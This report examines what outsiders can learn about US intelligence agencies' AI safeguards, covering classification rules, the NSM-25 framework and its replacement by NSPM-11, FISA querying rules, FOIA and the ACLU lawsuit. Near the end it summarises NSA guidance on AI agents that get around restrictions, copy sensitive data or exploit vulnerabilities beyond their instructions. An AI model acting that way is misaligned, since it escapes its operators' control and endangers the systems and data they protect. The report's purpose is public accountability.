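# What the public can know about security agencies' AI safeguards

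## What is kept secret, and by whom

Intelligence, defence and other state security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to put under surveillance, search at an airport, add to a watchlist or target with lethal force, according to *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US law and policy website Just Security. How the agencies keep these systems reliable, lawful and under human control is largely unknown outside them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, publishes little on the subject. Some private users of advanced AI, among them Google and hedge funds, also publish little, though to varying degrees. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a public Frontier Safety Framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the laboratory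 for the framework's latest update.

Anyone judging the risk from outside needs to know how much damage a system could do and what safeguards would prevent it. Commercial models of the same year give at least a rough idea of what an agency's models can do, but its safeguards are much harder to guess. An agency that tests its models carefully looks the same as one that skips the tests if neither publishes anything, so an outsider's estimate depends on how far they trust the agency in general. The people these systems are used on are in an even worse position because, as Just Security points out, they often don't know they are under surveillance and so have little chance to contest a mistake.

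The worry that a security agency could secretly build dangerous AI predates today's models. The forum post *Snowdenizing UFAI* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", a system whose goals conflict with human welfare) names the US defence and intelligence community as a top candidate to build artificial general intelligence, arguing that it has the money and can hire the talent. It cites the Manhattan Project as the precedent for a giant secret programme that could endanger everyone. The post gives no evidence that such an AI project exists.

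An AI safeguard here means any rule, test, technical control or review meant to keep an AI system reliable, lawful and under human control. For example, an agency might ban its staff from putting someone on a watchlist solely because a model recommended it. Before deploying a model, staff might test it on cases whose right answers they already know and hold it back if it gets too many wrong. The agency might also log what each employee asks the model and what it answers, so that a reviewer can audit the exchanges months later. Any of these safeguards can exist on paper and do nothing. Supervisors may ignore the ban, the test cases may be easier than the real ones, and reviewers may never open the log.

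### Four things an outsider may not know

An outsider may not know whether a system exists, what the agency uses it for, which safeguards apply to it, or whether those safeguards work. Public discussion tends not to distinguish between these questions, though an agency can be quite open about one while keeping another secret.

In a hypothetical case, an agency intercepts 100,000 messages a day, and its analysts have time to read 2,000. It builds a model that ranks the messages by likely importance, and the analysts read from the top. The director mentions the model in a speech and says that it helps analysts set priorities, so the public knows that it exists and roughly how it is used. She does not mention the safeguards, which remain secret: the agency forbids the model to rank messages between two people inside the country, tested it before deployment, and logs every ranking.

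If the safeguards leaked, an outsider would learn that the agency tested the model, but not the result. Suppose the testers took 500 old messages that experienced analysts had marked as important, and the model ranked 450 of them high enough for somebody to read, missing one in ten. Suppose also that all 500 were in two languages, and that the agency has since used the model on a third, in which it misses four in ten. The agency could still truthfully say, "We test our models before we deploy them." An outside judge of risk would most want to know the miss rate in the third language, but the agency has more reason to hide that figure than any other, because a target who learned it would know which language to write in.

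The four do not always become public in that order. A government may publish a rule that covers all of an agency's AI while keeping the list of systems classified, meaning that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may legally see it. Outsiders then know about a safeguard but can't name any system it applies to.

In a real case similar to the invented one, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) uses AI in its Threat Intake Processing System, which processes and scores tips that arrive by telephone, online and from social media. The bureau has published a privacy impact assessment of the system, which is meant to explain how it handles personal data and what risks follow. Just Security found that the assessment doesn't mention AI. The system and its general purpose were public, but a reader of the assessment would not have known that the system contained a model whose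 safeguards might need asking about. According to the same article, agencies often issue these assessments years after a system has gone into operation, and skip new notices for new capabilities on the theory that an old notice covers them.

The agency itself may also not know whether its safeguards work. Secrecy reduces the number of people who could find an error, and those who remain may lack the skill. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, no party to the classified benchmarking of AI models under Executive Order 14409, a US presidential order, has the technical expertise to catch mistakes. The proposal would have the US Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. It would not make the results public, so the checking could improve without the public learning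 any more about the safeguards.

### Three causes of silence

Legal classification is the most familiar cause of secrecy. An official who wants to describe a classified safeguard may not do so until someone with the authority declassifies the information. Classification also extends well beyond operational details. According to TechTarget's *National Security Agency*, the number of people who work for the NSA and its budget are both classified, and an agency that withholds such basic facts is unlikely to volunteer a model's error rate. Some classification is excessive even by the government's own standards, and Just Security calls overclassification a well-recognised obstacle to sharing information within government and with the public. But information can be declassified. US law requires the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to review significant opinions of the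 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises certain kinds of surveillance, and to release as much of them as is practicable. The released opinions describe how a surveillance activity works and where agencies broke the rules.

Companies decide for themselves what to keep secret, without an official classifying their documents. A hedge fund has a motive for secrecy because its trading model earns money only while competitors lack it, and an honest account of how staff test and limit the model may reveal what it does. AI developers have similar motives. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which analyses 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, argues that competition is leading companies to keep more of their research findings internal. According to the paper, this confines essential safeguards to separate corporate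 efforts and limits both the spread of knowledge and public accountability.

The remaining cause of secrecy is that often nobody is required to publish. AI companies began voluntarily releasing their safety policies in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had done so by August 2025. When a company promises voluntarily to publish, it still decides when. Google had committed to publish reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of the safety tests, as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* noted.

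Governments can create the same gap by exempting some systems from their rules. The Biden administration's guidance for US agencies required transparency, risk assessments and independent testing, but it did not cover national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. Since June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has governed AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum assigns accountability to commanders, directors and agency heads, all inside the chain of command.

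The cause of secrecy matters partly because the remedies differ. Declassification does not release a trade secret, and a new duty to publish does little if everything it covers is classified. The cause also affects what an outsider can infer. Classification hides good safeguards as well as bad ones, so an agency's silence under it is weak evidence either way. If an organisation is free to speak and would gain from showing good results, its silence counts against it somewhat more, though fear of lawsuits or competitors could also explain it. In practice, the causes overlap. A commercial model on a classified network may be subject to both the vendor's confidentiality and the government's classification, with neither party required to publish.

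### What the NSA does, and whom it advises

The NSA has two missions, foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which create opposing pressures on disclosure. The agency is part of the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, it leads the government's work in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, which includes both missions. Its signals intelligence mission supplies policymakers and military forces with information drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Its cybersecurity mission aims to "prevent and eradicate threats to U.S. national security systems", according to NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning*.

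Most of what the NSA publishes on AI comes from its role in protecting other people's computers, which requires it to tell those people what to do. Its role in intercepting communications gives it every reason to keep its methods secret. Its AI announcements since November 2023 consist mainly of security guidance, much of it written with allied agencies, for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. Guidance issued in spring 2026 covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) described it as advice for critical infrastructure and defence. In October 2026 the NSA and two civilian agencies followed it with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, according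 to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

None of this shows which safeguards apply to the models that the NSA uses on its own intercepts. The NSA addressed an April 2024 document on secure deployment to owners of national security systems. It owns such systems itself, so it may well follow its own advice, but outsiders can't confirm that it does. Even if it does, guidance on protecting a model from theft or tampering doesn't cover whose messages the model may rank or how many it may miss. A September 2024 podcast episode comes closer to the agency's own practice. In it, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, discussed uses that the agency had already found for AI. That the NSA has such an officer is also a small piece of public information about how it governs its AI.

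On its recruitment page, the NSA promises to foster "public understanding" of its mission and to provide "complete transparency" to those who authorise and oversee its work. Under this arrangement, the public doesn't need the miss rate, because overseers with clearances can ask for it. That is a serious answer to the objection that secrecy leaves the agency unchecked, but outsiders must then ask whether the overseers do request the figure and whether they would recognise a bad answer.

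### "Super intelligence" in official documents

Many recent US documents no longer use the word "AI". President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what the founders of the field envisioned. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the full text, attributed the change to AI's growing unpopularity with the public.

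The order changes only the term, not what it covers. It defines super intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A simple program that sorts tips could qualify. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a so far hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in practically every field, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of the confusion. The October 2026 practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. This definition covers any AI agent, but a reader could mistake the phrase for an official admission that superhuman machines have escaped.

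The official meaning may still change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. For now, both terms are in use. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and agencies need not revise their older regulations and contracts. The NSA has renamed its Artificial Intelligence Security Center the *Super Intelligence Security Center* on its website. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies had not switched by December. Anyone looking for an agency's safeguards therefore has to search for both terms.

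## Laws and orders that keep agencies' AI safeguards out of view

Suppose testers at the invented agency write a report on the message-ranking model, covering the rule on domestic messages and the miss rate of four in ten in the third language. Ordinary rules, starting with the marking the testers put at the top of the first page, will keep the report from the public without anyone ordering a cover-up.

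### How a safeguard document becomes classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out who may classify information and why. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials with delegated authority may classify information for the first time. They must find that the government owns or controls the information and that it falls into one of eight categories. They must also expect its disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

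Two of the eight categories closely fit the testers' report. One covers intelligence activities, sources, methods and cryptology, which includes the ranking model. The other covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems related to national security, and a 40 per cent miss rate in a known language is a vulnerability.

The testers probably lack the power to classify information for the first time, but they don't need it to mark a document as classified. Anyone who quotes or summarises classified information must copy its marking into the new document. Agencies also write classification guides, which list the facts that staff must mark and the level for each. If the guide lists the model's existence as Secret, every paragraph that reveals the model is Secret, including the one about the rule that protects people inside the country. Most classified documents get their markings this way,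 so a senior official may never consider whether the public could safely read about a particular safeguard.

The order does limit classification. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. They also may not classify it where there is significant doubt about the need, and they must mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Outsiders would struggle to enforce these limits because they would need to see a document to know whether an official had broken them. Classification expires after ten years by default, but an official may set 25, and some information stays secret for longer. The miss rate might therefore become public in 2036 or 2051, long after the agency has replaced the model.

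Even an unclassified paragraph of a report may stay unpublished. Under section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law may compel the NSA to disclose its organisation, its functions or information about its activities. The agency can rely on this to withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to government records, which also has its own exemptions. The report will probably be preserved, though. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how agencies should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. Agencies must preserve such records, but that duty does not require them to show the records to anyone.

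### The exemption for national security systems

The legal label "national security system" is why a security agency, unlike civilian agencies, has no list of AI uses to publish. Classification is a separate restriction that bars the agency from publishing certain facts.

The civilian rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and administration. Its memorandum M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices. The memorandum does not cover AI that forms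 part of a national security system.

Federal information-security law treats a system as a national security system if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptology related to national security, command of military forces or equipment built into a weapon, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times, so moving it to a classified network can be enough. A commercial chatbot that summarises reports for a civilian department falls under M-25-21, but it would not if it did the same job on a classified network.

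Intelligence agencies have a broader exemption, which depends on who uses the AI rather than what it does. An intelligence agency's tool for sorting job applications might not be part of a national security system, but OMB still only encourages, and does not require, the agency to follow M-25-21's high-impact practices.

The exemptions also apply to the public inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required most agencies to publish theirs by 28 January 2026. For each deployed high-impact use, agencies must report whether they tested the system before deployment, whether anyone reviewed it independently, whether it has a fail-safe, and whether people affected can appeal. An outsider would want to ask the NSA nearly the same questions. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to fill in the form, and other agencies leave out any use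 that is part of a national security system. The trade publication FedScoop reported that the government-wide inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than a year earlier, with none from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

If the Pentagon waives a minimum practice for an ordinary system, such as one used in personnel work, it must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Intelligence agencies don't have this duty. The NSA is part of the Pentagon but is also an intelligence agency, so the intelligence agencies' fuller exemption covers it.

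Civilian agencies may leave an AI use out of the public inventory if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. They may not leave it out to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or error. The classification order contains a very similar restriction. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency must still publish the number of practices it waived. The guidance does not require the NSA to publish even that number.

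### What the 2024 framework required

M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies for national security systems. When OMB issued it in April 2025, the most detailed of those policies was NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden had signed on 24 October 2024. NSM-25 called for a framework of safeguards that would be public as far as was feasible and lawful, and it told departments to make their own guidance unclassified and public where they could. It also had a classified annex, so the public could not see all of the 2024 rules.

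The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track or profile people solely for exercising constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people on grounds such as race or religion. They could not use it to infer someone's emotions from personal data without a lawful and justified reason, or to infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight, or circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a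 president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Two of these bans, on suppressing speech and on discrimination, covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Others went beyond existing law. No general law requires a warning on an AI-written intelligence report, for instance, so the framework gave an analyst's supervisor a specific rule to enforce.

Below the bans came high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact if it strongly influenced certain decisions or activities, such as:

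- tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or job;
- deploying malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight and could behave in unintended ways.

Autonomous weapons fell under a separate Pentagon directive.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to determine that its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and check whether the data covered the range of inputs the system might receive. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system, though that person could work for the same agency. The agency also had to train staff in the system's limits and the danger of trusting it too much, and keep monitoring the system after deployment.

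These practices could have caught the failure in the invented agency. The check on data might have shown that the test messages were all in two languages, and monitoring might have detected the misses in the third. But it's unclear whether the practices would have applied. A model that ranks messages for analysts to read is only indirectly connected to any action against a person, and the agency itself judged whether each use was high-impact. If it had decided that the ranking model was not high-impact, the framework would only have encouraged it to follow the practices.

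An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also sent the adviser a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, which described the risks of each use and how the agency was managing those risks.

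The public would have seen much less than the adviser. The White House framework required the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and other department heads to publish a yearly count of waivers. Departments had to keep public lists of any banned or high-impact categories they added, with classified annexes if necessary. Oversight officials had to report at least once a year, publicly as far as secrecy rules allowed. The inventory, which described each high-impact use, stayed inside the government.

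Agencies had 180 days to start following the minimum practices, which put the deadline in late April 2025. The framework was replaced on 5 June 2026, so the practices were mandatory for just over thirteen months.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration justified the change in a White House fact sheet by saying that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 sets broad aims in section 2 and leaves most of the detail to later documents.

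Section 2(c), on assurance, requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. These definitions are sensible but contain no thresholds, so the invented agency could call its model reliable in two languages without saying anything about the third. The same section bars suppliers from keeping the power to switch off or secretly alter a system the government depends on.

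Section 2(d), on accountability, forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban depends almost entirely on what other laws permit, so its effect could change without an amendment to the memorandum.

Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, but lets agencies waive this requirement for up to a year. An agency might, for example, keep a vendor whose model it needs for an operation. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days, but they don't have to tell the public or Congress. Unlike the 2024 waivers, these don't release an agency from testing the supplier's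 model.

Section 3(c) comes closest to replacing the framework. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in them, with reporting requirements. The policy should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as appropriate. If the drafters took that instruction seriously, the policy could restore much of the 2024 list, since M-25-21 also requires testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Section 3(c) doesn't require OMB and the committee to publish the policy. Section 3(d) called for a classified annex by the same date.

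Section 3(f) of the memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the framework. The rescission took effect immediately, so the old minimum practices ended three months before their replacement was due. Agencies may have kept following them, or their own internal rules, in the meantime.

Two more safeguard documents were due by 3 October 2026, but the memorandum sets no deadline for publishing them. Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices. Section 5(f) orders standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, written "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials review both before publication, but the memorandum qualifies publication with "where appropriate" only for the test methods.

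The annex is secret by design. No public version of the governance policy, the risk strategy or the test methods is known, so outsiders can't tell whether these are late, under review, or finished and in use on classified networks.

| | NSM-25 and its framework (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, set out in public | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
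| High-impact uses | Public definition and list | No such category in the memorandum |
| Minimum practices | Risk assessment, realistic testing, evaluation, training, monitoring | General duty to test; policy due 3 September, methods due 3 October |
| Waivers | From safeguards; up to a year, renewable | From contract termination; up to a year |
| Who learns of waivers | National security adviser within three days; public gets a yearly count | Science and national security advisers within 30 days |
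| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | None in the memorandum; reporting rules left to the September policy |
| Protection for staff who report concerns | Agencies to update it for AI | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Framework public; department guidance public where feasible | Risk strategy after review; test methods "where appropriate"; no provision for the governance policy |
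| Classified annex | Yes | Due 3 September |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objected within days in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC said the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how, and offers nothing in place of the 2024 framework. It also objected that the wording on privacy refers to "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also extend to many non-citizens. The memorandum separately requires AI use to respect the Constitution, so the phrase can't remove anyone's rights, but an official might read it to mean that only citizens' privacy matters.

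Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, defended the memorandum in one of the two essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He argues that the government depends on AI that it didn't build and can't replicate, and that the memorandum is a reasonable way to manage that dependence. He says it requires both speed and safeguards, backs them with contracts and the government's own testing, and puts responsibility on the people who already have authority. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation, and he considers it unresolved who decides what counts as lawful use.

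The two sides are closer than they first appear. EPIC was right that the memorandum contains no list of practices like the one it abolished, and Nguyen could fairly reply in June that the list was coming. But his defence rests on documents that outsiders still can't read, so accepting it means trusting the agencies. EPIC's complaint about missing detail remains true of everything the public can see.

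Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other essay, saw more continuity than change, since both presidents made humans in the chain of command responsible for AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift towards putting speed of adoption first. Horowitz is persuasive about the stated principles, but there has been a large change in the rules that an outsider could hold an agency to. Horowitz himself doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and urged Congress to keep paying close attention.

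Congress may now find it harder to learn about AI safeguards from agencies' contractors. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed an order on federal contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarised it on the page of its NSPM-11 alert, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. If either decides that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold it. If a committee asked an AI company how an agency tests the company's model, the company would have to report the request first.

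### Safeguards that remain public

Some rules are still public. M-25-21 refers readers to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' AI ethics principles and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, and Horowitz suggested that a rewrite could make it easier for the public to understand.

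The most detailed public safeguards were written for surveillance, before language models came into wide use. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, ostensibly in response to concerns about warrantless surveillance inside the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains that the section reaches widely because almost everyone's online data is likely to pass through American infrastructure. Agencies also collect a great many messages from Americans, because Americans talk to foreigners. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* explains that Congress therefore told the government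 to "minimize" how it keeps and uses those messages.

The agencies carry out that instruction through written procedures, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews. Targeting procedures govern whom an agency may monitor, querying procedures govern how staff may search what it has collected, and minimisation procedures govern what it may keep and share. The government has released redacted versions of all three. These releases show that an agency can publish much about its safeguards while hiding its targets and techniques.

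Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*, surveillance may continue until March 2027 under certifications the court had already approved.

Faiza Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using large language models on material collected through such surveillance erodes the published querying and minimisation rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

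The querying rules could fail when an analyst searches through an AI model. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. That covers an analyst who types an American's name into a search box, and the procedures can require a reason for the search and a record of it. If the analyst instead asks a model to summarise everything in the database about a foreign company's suppliers, the answer may describe an American's private messages, although the analyst typed no American's name and the log shows no search for one.

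Minimisation could fail in a similar way. Staff may be told to delete a message, but if their agency has already trained a model on it, deleting the original doesn't reliably remove what the model learned. Under the 2024 framework, departments had to set rules for models trained on information that later proved inaccurate, improperly obtained or too sensitive, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention the problem.

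An agency could close both gaps by treating every question to a model as a query and by keeping unreviewed messages out of training data. It may have done so in a blacked-out passage or in internal guidance, so Patel's argument is strongest as a warning about what readers can infer. A published procedure may be genuine and still poorly reflect how an agency handles the same messages with a model.

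### The European exclusions

The European Union's AI Act also leaves national security largely outside its rules. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company does the work. The article does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. The Act doesn't apply to a face-recognition system sold only to an intelligence service, but if the company also sells it to police forces, it has to meet the Act's requirements for that market. A system built for the military likewise comes under the Act once someone uses it for ordinary policing. American rules define their exclusions by computer system or agency, whereas the EU defines its exclusion by purpose. A European intelligence service might therefore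 use a model that its maker has had to document and test for civilian customers, though the Act gives the public no view of how the service uses it. The public's view of policing is also limited, because the Act puts the registration of high-risk police and border systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. The convention excludes national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. That condition gives critics a standard to cite, which Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act does not. But it doesn't require intelligence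 services to publish their safeguards, so a critic who suspects a breach would still need another source of information about what the service does.

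## What statements, records requests, leaks and audits have revealed

Beyond the published rules, the public has to rely on agencies' voluntary statements, records released on request, leaks, and what auditors and cleared legislators make public. From these sources, outsiders can learn a fair amount about whether an AI system exists and what an agency uses it for, less about which safeguards apply, and very little about whether those safeguards work.

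### Statements by the NSA

NSA officials talk more readily about how the agency uses AI than about its safeguards. According to a court complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2024), they have publicly described using AI to identify speakers, process human language and monitor US networks. On its page about the case, the ACLU adds that the agency uses AI to monitor its own analysts at work. This monitoring could be a safeguard if it flags improper searches, but the ACLU's description would also fit a system that measures how fast analysts work, which would not protect the people in the database.

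In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts sift large amounts of data and make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). That description would fit the invented agency's message-ranking model, but it would fit a program that summarises technical reports on malware just as well.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made the most direct recent statement about a safeguard at an event in Maryland in August 2026. He said that using AI models' output would "always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). He did not say which models the agency uses, though press reports have named Mythos, made by the AI company Anthropic.

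Kosiba was talking about legal compliance, so his assurance may not cover accuracy. Even if it does, human checking catches some errors much better than others. At the invented agency, the model ranks 100,000 messages a day and analysts read the top 2,000. An analyst who opens a birthday greeting that the model ranked too high will see the mistake. But if the model ranks an important message in the third language too low, it ends up among the 98,000 that nobody opens, and rechecking the 2,000 won't find it.

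Catching that kind of error requires reading a large sample of the messages the model ranked low. If 100 of the 98,000 messages were important, a reviewer who read 500 at random each day would find an important one about every two days. The NSA may well do something like this, but Kosiba's sentence would be true whether or not it did.

His assurance still has some value because it gives critics a standard of the agency's own to cite, which they would otherwise lack. A senior official has said on the record that a person always checks the output, so evidence that the agency acted on unchecked output would contradict him.

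The NSA's October 2026 guidance on AI incidents is much more detailed, but it is mostly about systems other than the agency's own. In its press release of 20 October, the NSA gives examples of what an AI agent might do that its user did not intend, such as getting around restrictions to reach a system it should not use, copying sensitive data elsewhere, or exploiting a vulnerability to gain access. The guidance's ten practices are meant to help organisations plan for, recognise, contain and report such incidents.

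The NSA encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. It calls them particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems, which seems to include its own staff. But the release contains nothing about whether the NSA has adopted the practices itself, whether it runs agents on its intercepts, or whether one of its agents has ever caused an incident.

The guidance shows that some NSA staff understand how an agent can escape its instructions, so if the agency lacks a safeguard against this, ignorance is a poor explanation. It is unknown whether the office that writes the guidance has any say over the offices that run the models.

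### Records requests

FOIA lets anyone ask for the documents behind such statements. An agency has 20 working days to respond. It may withhold whatever falls under one of nine exemptions, three of which matter most here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, which for the NSA includes section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959. Exemption 5 covers privileged documents, such as legal advice and internal discussion before a decision.

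The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so records often arrive with passages blacked out. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can sue. The judge may read the disputed pages in private, but judges usually accept the agency's sworn explanation if it is detailed and plausible.

If someone asked the NSA for a document like the testers' report on the message-ranking model, the agency could withhold the miss rate under Exemption 1 because it is classified. If an official later declassified the rate, the agency could still withhold it under Exemption 3, because section 6 applies whether or not information is classified. Courts have not required the NSA to show that releasing such information would do any harm.

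An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the agency's attempts to suppress news of the project, the CIA would not say whether it had any. The rationale is that if an agency said it had no records when it had none, and said they were classified when it had some, a foreign government could map its activities by sending in requests.

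The NSA has used this response to conceal whether it worked with an AI developer, though on a different subject. After Google disclosed a cyberattack in January 2010, EPIC, the campaign group that later criticised NSPM-11, asked the NSA for records of any agreement with the company. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A Glomar response therefore prevents outsiders from learning even whether the requested records exist.

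An agency's refusal to confirm or deny that a record exists is harder to defend once officials have acknowledged the record in public. The ACLU used this in March 2024 by requesting documents that officials had already disclosed the existence of. One was a finished study of AI and machine learning in the NSA's missions, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, had discussed publicly, as Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023) reported. Another was a joint evaluation by the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA, dated October 2022. According to FedScoop, the request also covered several NSA roadmaps from January 2023 onwards and documents on proposed uses of AI since January 2022.

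The agencies had released nothing by 25 April 2024, so the ACLU sued the NSA, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The case is in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records* (2024).

ACLU staff members Rather and Toomey argued that the secrecy broke the government's own promises. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had named transparency as a core principle of its AI ethics framework, but the agencies had not released any of these documents, even with parts blacked out. Rather and Toomey argued that the public could not tell whether the NSA had safeguards, and that biased or faulty models could lead to more surveillance, immigration consequences or a wrongful arrest.

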